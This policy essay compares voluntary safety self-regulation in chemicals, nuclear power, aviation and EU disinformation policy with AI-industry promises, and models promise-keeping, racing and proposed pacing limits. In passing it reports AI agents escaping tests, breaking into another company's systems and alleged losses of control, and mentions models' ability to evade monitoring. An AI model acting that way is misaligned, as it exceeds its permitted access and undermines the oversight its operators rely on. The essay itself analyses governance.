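AI companies have made joint public safety promises only since 2023, but other industries have regulated themselves for much longer. A voluntary programme in the chemical industry did little to cut pollution, while one for American nuclear plants appears to have made them safer. Aviation shows how to get people to report near misses, and an EU code on disinformation shows what can happen when a voluntary promise gains legal backing.

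### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over that decade.

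Every member of the association had to join the programme, which listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the pollution code just by using less office paper (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

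King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government each year, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size and type of product.

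Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main models, members improved more slowly than non-members, even though the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that result depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

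Companies that struggle to cut pollution may be the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but should not directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana.

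The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of lost progress. The method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one of its plants to another. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no change in pollution per employee on average, with increases only in some versions of the model. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found that membership reduced pollution.

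The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

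### What outside certification changed

In 2005, the American association launched a compulsory system of outside certification, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. If the lack of inspection had been the programme's only weakness, members should then have started to improve faster than other companies.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after third-party certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

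The most likely explanation is that companies could pass the audits even if their emissions were high. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less to add because government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

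Certification of this kind sometimes works. In two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified facilities cut pollution more than others did. But the chemical industry's experience is a warning about AI audits that check only whether a company has a safety framework and follows its own procedures.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

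A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

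Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there, in front of the others. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The utilities' shared insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

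INPO gained this authority over time. A presentation published by CSIS says that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that senior executives responded by strengthening it. INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors found serious problems from 1984 on, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

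INPO still works in much the same way. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, puts INPO's annual budget at about $110 million, which is roughly $1.2 million for each of the country's 95 reactors. The commission noted that INPO matches industry salaries, which helps it hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

American reactors have become more reliable since the 1980s, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much. Every utility joined it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, which they can do in the chemical industry. INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from the NRC's. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that even the best-performing reactors get thousands of hours of federal inspection.

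INPO doesn't publish its inspectors' findings, which may make plants more open with them, but also means that the people who live nearby never see the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

### Aviation: why pilots report their own mistakes

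On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their approach clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting system for near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots and air traffic controllers. They can ring the person who filed a report for details, and then they remove anything that would identify that person. The analysts send alerts about urgent hazards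 and put anonymised reports in a public database. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly. The agency may still record the violation, but it cannot use the report against the pilot. Pilots with another violation in the previous five years do not get the waiver.

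Denmark provides striking evidence that such protection matters. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A 2001 law made reports confidential and protected those who filed them, and controllers filed more than 900 in the first year. The law also penalized controllers for not reporting, so the protection may not account for the whole increase. But errors almost certainly did not become 60 times as common in a year, so almost all of the extra reports must describe the kind of problems that controllers previously left unreported.

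As with AI incident registers, the number of reports does not show how common a hazard is, because a pilot who thinks radar has recorded a mistake has more reason to file a report than one who thinks nobody noticed. There is also no clean test of whether the system prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

Near-miss reporting is probably the easiest of these arrangements to copy for AI, because a warning can be useful even if nobody agrees on how to score a model's safety. But pilots can file reports without asking their airline, while an engineer who notices that an AI agent has escaped a test works for the company that might be sued over it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, but few engineers would think of themselves as whistleblowers for reporting a routine mistake. An AI reporting system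 would need to make such reports as ordinary as they are for pilots.

### Online platforms: a promise that moved into law

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements, remove fake accounts and help researchers. The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly, defined key terms differently and supplied too little data for anyone to check their claims.

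A stronger version of the code followed in 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. Each signatory still chose which commitments to accept. Twitter, now called X, left the code in May 2023.

Since July 2025, the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Very large platforms that sign it must have an independent auditor check every year whether they have kept their commitments. The Commission can treat compliance with the code as a sign that a platform is reducing the risks the Act requires it to address. Signing remains voluntary, but platforms must comply with the Act and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they break it.

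Legal backing made the promises more serious but also gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not accept the commitments on adding fact-checks to its search results and YouTube videos. AI companies may react the same way if legislators try to turn their promises into legal duties.

A company can end a voluntary commitment by withdrawing from it, as X did with the code, but X was still bound by the Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, partly for keeping a poor public archive of advertisements and for putting obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted data. The code also covers both subjects.

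It is much less clear whether users now see less disinformation. The first comparison of platforms commissioned under the code appeared in September 2023, five years after the original promises, and covered only three countries. There is no measurement from 2018 to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much difference the code has made.

### Do AI companies share the damage from one accident?

These industries have different kinds of outside check, and poor performers have very different amounts to lose:

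| | Outside check | What a poor performer risks | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemicals** | None required until 2005, then audits of management systems | Very little under the programme | Environmental regulators, with no formal role in the programme |
| **Nuclear power** | Peer inspection about every two years | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, shutdown | The NRC, which can close a plant |
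| **Aviation reporting** | NASA analysts read the reports | Penalties that a prompt report could have avoided | The FAA, which can suspend a licence |
| **Disinformation code** | Yearly audits since 2025 | Fines, if it also breaks the law | The European Commission |

An industry has a reason to police itself when one member's accident hurts them all. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility had to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. The number of companies matters too, because each one is tempted to let the others pay for safety. Suppose a precaution costs one company *c* and saves the industry *S* in lost trust and stricter rules. If *N* companies of equal size share the benefit, the company gains by paying for the precaution alone only if

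*c* < *S*/*N*

If *c* is $10 million and *S* is $120 million, each of six companies would gain $20 million, so any one of them should pay. Each of 26 nuclear utilities would gain only $4.6 million, so they would need further pressure, such as INPO's grades. The White House accord has six signatories, which suggests free riding should be less of a problem for frontier AI than it was for nuclear power or chemicals.

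However, the calculation leaves out competition. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company may gain business from a rival's scandal. Companies also have no shared reason to prevent harm that the public never connects with AI, such as a doctor's gradual loss of skill. King and Lenox point out that an industry can protect its reputation by managing public perception instead of fixing the problem.

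### Could AI companies inspect each other?

INPO's inspectors come from other utilities. Many utilities did not compete for customers when INPO began, so they had little reason to steal one another's secrets. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an engineer inspecting a rival could learn training methods worth a great deal of money. According to the commission, the head of the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling warned that an oil-industry version of INPO might face a similar problem, because companies could be reluctant to share confidential technical information. Antitrust law can also limit how competitors punish each other.

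In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of peer review. They tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, which covered problems such as sycophancy. Neither company inspected the other's internal procedures, so the exercise could not have revealed weak security around an unreleased model. A neutral body with its own well-paid staff could inspect more, but it would have to stay out of politics. INPO does not promote nuclear power, and the commission thought the oil industry's main lobby group was unfit to run a safety institute because it had opposed stronger regulation.

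The AI industry also has no shared insurer that companies depend on, so an unfavorable audit does not automatically raise a company's costs.

### Is there a credible regulator?

INPO could press the owner of Peach Bottom because the NRC could close the plant. The commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that failed where government had stepped back. In 2004, the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to see the danger in their mortgage investments. Power companies also had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

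The EU's AI Office has comparable power over frontier developers, but the United States has no federal equivalent. California's fines are a minor expense for a leading AI company, whereas the owner of a nuclear reactor loses all income from it when it is closed.

A regulator's strength can also change with the government. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, under an executive order to focus on encouraging new nuclear power. The proposal may only remove outdated requirements. If it weakens oversight, it will test how well INPO works with less support from the regulator.

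### Where the comparison fails

Outsiders could judge the chemical programme because the law made every large factory report its emissions in pounds. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' radiation exposure. AI has no comparable measure of safety, and Bommasani and colleagues say it still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 or more losses of control, but nobody can compare that number with another company's record without knowing how many tests each company ran and what each counted as a loss of control.

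Some useful measures would not require agreement on what makes a model safe. Using a shared definition of unauthorized access, companies could report how many times per million tasks an agent entered a system without permission. This rate would not measure flattery or dependence, but inspectors could use it to see whether unauthorized access was becoming rarer.

AI also changes much faster than these industries. American reactors use a small number of designs and run for decades, so inspectors who visit every two years can follow the same machine through its life. In two years, an AI developer may replace its leading model several times. INPO began to monitor plants continuously in 2014 to catch a decline between visits, and an AI inspector would need to monitor continuously from the start.

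The institutions in these other industries also took years to mature. INPO took most of a decade to establish its authority, and the disinformation code took almost seven years to gain legal backing. American chemical companies had been in Responsible Care for more than 15 years before outside certification became compulsory. AI companies could copy much of this design without repeating the delays, but their systems, unlike industrial plants, do not stay the same between inspections.

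## When is a voluntary promise enough, and when does it need law behind it?

A voluntary promise is usually enough when it costs a company little to keep, or when outsiders would quickly notice if the company broke it. It is least reliable when breaking it is profitable, is hard to detect and mainly harms people who are not customers. A law can change those conditions, but it can also require the wrong thing. Many governments therefore combine promises with law.

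### A simple model of promise-keeping

Suppose a company gains *C* by breaking a promise, for example by releasing a model before it finishes the tests it said it would run. Outsiders find out with probability *p*, and the company then loses *L* in customers, lawsuits and fines. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

*p* × *L* ≥ *C*

Suppose a company would gain $50 million (*C*) by breaking its promise, with a 0.2 probability (*p*) of losing $100 million (*L*) as a result. Its expected loss is $20 million, so it breaks the promise and comes out $30 million ahead on average. If an audit raises *p* to 0.6, the expected loss rises to $60 million and the company keeps the promise.

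A larger penalty would also work, but with *p* at 0.2, *L* would have to reach $250 million. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would raise *L* only from $100 million to $101 million. A law with small fines therefore has to work mainly by making discovery more likely or by giving customers and courts a reason to act.

The example also shows why a company might not volunteer for an audit. It is $30 million better off without one, so it will agree only if someone offers it a reward worth more than $30 million plus the auditor's fee.

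The scores for the 2023 White House promises fit this model. All 16 companies did what was cheap and easy to check, such as describing their models' abilities, but only one showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. This is weak support, because the scores counted only public evidence.

A company can also rewrite its promise instead of breaking it. If announcing a weaker promise costs *R* in bad publicity, the company keeps the original only when *C* is no larger than *p* × *L* and no larger than *R*. With *R* at $10 million, the audit makes no difference, because the company saves $40 million by changing the text. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 20 companies eventually signed, lets signatories change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. That condition raises *R* a little, since a weak explanation is embarrassing.

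People who run companies also care about things other than money. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Employees who are willing to resign over a broken promise raise *L*, and employees who are willing to talk to a journalist raise *p*.

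### Why two careful companies may still race

A company's gain from breaking a promise depends partly on what its rivals do. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 0, B earns 80 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 80, B earns 0 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

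If company B is careful, company A does better by being careful too, because the accidents that come with rushing cost more than the extra sales bring in. But if B rushes, A loses its customers by being careful, so A does better by rushing too. Both companies would prefer that both be careful, but they can end up rushing because neither trusts the other.

If *q* is A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful, A expects to earn 100*q* by being careful and 80*q* + 40(1 − *q*) by rushing. A therefore has reason to be careful only if *q* is at least two thirds. A public promise helps if it convinces A that B is at least that likely to be careful.

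Trust is harder to maintain with more companies. The White House accord has six signatories, so each has five rivals. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is 59%. That is below the two thirds each company needs when a single company that rushes can take all the others' customers.

A rule that applies to both companies changes the payoffs. If the expected penalty for rushing is $20 million, A needs only a one-third chance that B will be careful to make being careful worthwhile. If the expected penalty is above $40 million, each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Neither then pays the penalty, and both earn more than they would in a race. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to have this effect.

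The same penalty works even if rushing past a careful rival would earn $120 million instead of $80 million. A promise alone is useless in that case, because each company would rush even if it were certain that the other would not. All of this assumes that the rule requires precautions that make people safer. A rule that requires a pointless test costs both companies money without reducing the risk.

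AI companies have given the kind of reasons this model predicts. OpenAI reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model without them, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training partly because others might not pause. These explanations are convenient, but both companies are also in effect saying that they would do more if they could count on their competitors to do the same.

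### The case for relying on promises

Companies can agree on a promise much faster than a legislature can pass a law. The six signatories reached the White House accord about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, while Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report "rendered obsolete" by new technology and a lack of consensus.

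Companies also know things that legislators cannot. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI had privately tracked one measure of its models' progress since at least 2019 and published it only in November 2026, so no legislator could have based a limit on it before then. A voluntary rule is also easier to correct. Anthropic identified serious problems with the measure within two weeks of its publication, but a statute based on it might have stayed in force for years.

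Companies in different countries can also make similar promises without an agreement between their governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little about how to regulate powerful generative models, while Chinese companies were making safety promises similar to Western ones. Such promises cannot replace a treaty, but they can give engineers in both countries a common vocabulary.

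Londono's assessment for the Cato Institute welcomed the White House accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londono also argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can block a model for being dangerous might also block one for giving answers the government dislikes. This concern is realistic, since China's pre-release tests cover political speech.

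The Trump administration's case rests largely on its view that developers already police themselves well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the September meeting that developers were "moving together as one". Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Policing by rivals would be valuable because they have expertise that a regulator may lack. But under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers of control gives one company the right to inspect another.

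### The case for binding rules

Much of the harm from AI falls on people who have no contract with the company responsible. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in, and the Philadelphia police had not asked for Anthropic's model. In the promise-keeping model, outsiders' losses affect the company's decision only if they become part of *L* through a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. If a broken promise does $500 million of damage to outsiders but costs the company only $100 million, the company will take risks that are not worth taking for society as a whole.

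A promise also binds only those who make it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, and a developer with no reputation to protect has little reason to sign anything. Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor, argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that a company with a stricter standard falls behind, so voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". His claim is sometimes too strong, since a hospital or bank may pay extra for a supplier it trusts, but it is more accurate for safeguards that customers cannot see.

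Companies can also withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it becomes a burden. They can lobby against a statute, but they can't repeal it themselves. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Supporters of voluntary action can reply that laws are less permanent than they look. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months a few days before they were due to start. A national law also doesn't bind foreign rivals, so it has the same weakness Fauchet sees in voluntary promises, which don't bind companies that haven't made them. Fauchet accepts this and calls for a global agreement, but also expects any standard to need revision within a year or two, and treaties seldom change that quickly. Complying with a law also costs small companies relatively more than large ones,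 so customers may be left with fewer suppliers.

Supporters of binding rules can answer that a law need not contain technical details. It can require a company to prevent unauthorised access without specifying how, or let a regulator update the details. They answer the argument about knowledge by saying that a government can demand the information it lacks.

A recent voluntary review illustrates both the case for voluntary promises and the case for law. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, with more access than outsiders normally get. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose the redactions and to list important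 evidence it could not discuss. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets, but a law could let a regulator read the full version without publishing it.

If a developer wants to try a new test for flattery, a voluntary promise is probably enough for now, because nobody knows which test works best. A legal duty makes more sense for telling the authorities that an agent has entered another company's network, since everyone knows how to send such a report and the developer has an obvious reason not to.

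### Preparing for promises and laws to fail

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it takes effect. They want institutional reform, and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

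Resilience means society can absorb a failure and recover. A hospital is more resilient if it can still work when its AI system is down, and a bank is more resilient if it calls a customer back before acting on an unusual voice request. Such measures reduce harm whether or not the developer kept its promise. They also protect against harm from models that no promise or law can reach, such as open-weight models already on private computers.

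One weakness of resilience is that potential victims often pay for it. A small charity may have to buy better security because a developer tested its AI agents carelessly. Resilience also offers less protection against irreversible harm, where the case for prevention is strongest. It therefore works better as an addition to promises and laws than as a substitute for them.

### When companies ask for common limits

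In late 2026, leading developers began to ask for limits on themselves. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a specific proposal, which Altman endorsed.

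Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" that they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or word fragment, after the first stage of training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and found that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, which means GPT-3.5 was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

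The measure is attractive because it would register general progress even if nobody had thought to test for a particular ability. But companies cannot yet compare their scores, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so a limit of 0.60 would stop only the second.

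Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit:

- **It misses later progress.** After the first stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.
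- **Companies could game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **It could push companies towards a riskier method.** If the limit applied only to the first stage, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce unwanted behaviour.

凤凰网's Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives another example. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would stop the less capable model first. Kaplan would also track models' ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

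Even with a perfect measure, this would be one of the hardest promises to keep voluntarily. A company that crossed the limit could gain a lead over every competitor, and if it scores itself in private, it is unlikely to be caught. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI's proposal nor its November essay on the pause includes outside checks, while Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators who would work inside the companies. Rivals who agree to slow down together might also break antitrust law, so they may need legislation even if they all want the limit.

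Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law alongside steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development in general.

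How much a national law could achieve is disputed. Lifland and colleagues argue that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy or steal. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead. Lifland would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

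In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping something easier to check than loss, the share of its computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how much they use for this and for other work, such as serving customers and safety research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That estimate depends on assumptions about a process nobody has observed, but the disclosures would be useful even without it, because they would raise *p* for any promise about how a company uses its computers.

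None of these limits would prevent everyday harms such as flattery or biased software.

### Writing existing promises into law

Legislators can turn a promise that leading companies have already made into a legal requirement for all similar companies. California did this when SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. The EU did something similar with information about models. In Seoul, companies promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) points out that the AI Act and the draft of its code of practice required companies to provide some of the same kinds of information.

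Writing a voluntary promise into law requires relatively little extra work from companies that already keep it, and it removes the advantage of those that never made it. Legislators can also see the measure in use before they require it. But they may adopt the weakest version that every company can accept, and a company that expects its next promise to become law may promise less.

A federal version could also prevent states from going further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026 that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also wants a single federal statute, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. A single statute would be simpler, but if Congress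 copied the states' narrow definition of an incident, no state could broaden it.

### When a false promise breaks the law

A promise can have legal force even if the company making it calls it voluntary. Under American consumer protection law, a company acts deceptively if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

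Privacy law shows how a voluntary promise can have law behind it. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but the FTC takes action when companies don't follow their published privacy policies. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

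The FTC or a state attorney general could treat a false statement about safety testing in much the same way, as California is trying to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Although Trump described the accord as "morally binding," a misleading claim to have followed it might still be illegal. But enforcement depends on officials who want to bring a case, and Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

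Deception law also cannot be used against a developer that promised nothing, and a statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. If the promise is technical, such as one about internal monitoring, a prosecutor would have to show that it mattered to ordinary customers. As with SB 53, specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so lawyers may discourage them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That advice could make promises more honest but also rarer.

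### The EU's code of practice

The EU gives companies a reason to accept specific commitments. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, requires signatories to write a safety framework, evaluate their models and send the AI Office a report on each one.

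Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act lets developers use the code to show that they meet their legal duties. A developer that doesn't sign must show this another way and can expect more questions. The Act also requires the European Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

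OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta still had to follow the law. In this respect the code is much stronger than the White House accord, which places no obligations on companies that don't sign.

The arrangement fails if the code is weak, because a company can then satisfy the regulator by doing too little. Industry may also have too much influence over the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the drafters held separate workshops with model developers while other participants had less access. Drafters need to talk to model developers, but they could publish what each company asked for and what they changed as a result.

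### Legal credit for voluntary audits

A government can also reward a company for accepting a voluntary check. Under California's SB 813, for example, a company may be able to use a voluntary audit as evidence that it took care if someone sues it. For the company in the promise-keeping model, that legal benefit would have to be worth more than $30 million plus the auditor's fee. It probably wouldn't be worth that much if the company expected few lawsuits.

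If the credit is too generous, companies will look for the easiest audit that earns it, and injured people will have a weaker case, as with a safe harbour for incident reports. One safeguard is to give credit only for what the auditor examined. An audit of a company's cybersecurity should not help it in a case about a chatbot's advice to a child.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system of this kind, in which government and industry would set evaluation standards together, private auditors would check compliance, and liability would still apply after harm. It includes measures to stop industry from capturing the joint body and making it serve companies instead of the public. The proposal draws on interviews with industry leaders and members of Congress, and on an analysis of 150 AI bills, so it is good evidence of what the two groups might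 accept, but not of how safe the results would be.

Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) urges caution about copying this model for AI. Frazier would limit new governance to clear market failures that affect AI's adoption and research, or to cases where regulatory uncertainty holds back important development. Economists also count harm to people outside a transaction as a market failure, so this principle could justify more regulation than Frazier seems to want.

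### A ladder of rising sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company does not respond. Their best-known diagram is a pyramid with the loss of a licence at the top and persuasion at the base, which is wide because regulators should settle most cases there.

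For an AI developer, the steps might look like this:

1. The regulator points out a problem and asks the company to fix it.
2. It demands documents and sets a deadline.
3. It orders a specific change and has an outside expert check it.
4. It fines the company.
5. It restricts or withdraws the model.

A cooperative company rarely gets past the first step, so both sides save money. A company that lies or delays faces rising costs, which it can reduce by cooperating. Persuasion works better because harsher measures are available. The same reasoning applies to promises made while a government is considering a law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make its accord binding, which gives the signatories a reason to make the accord look successful.

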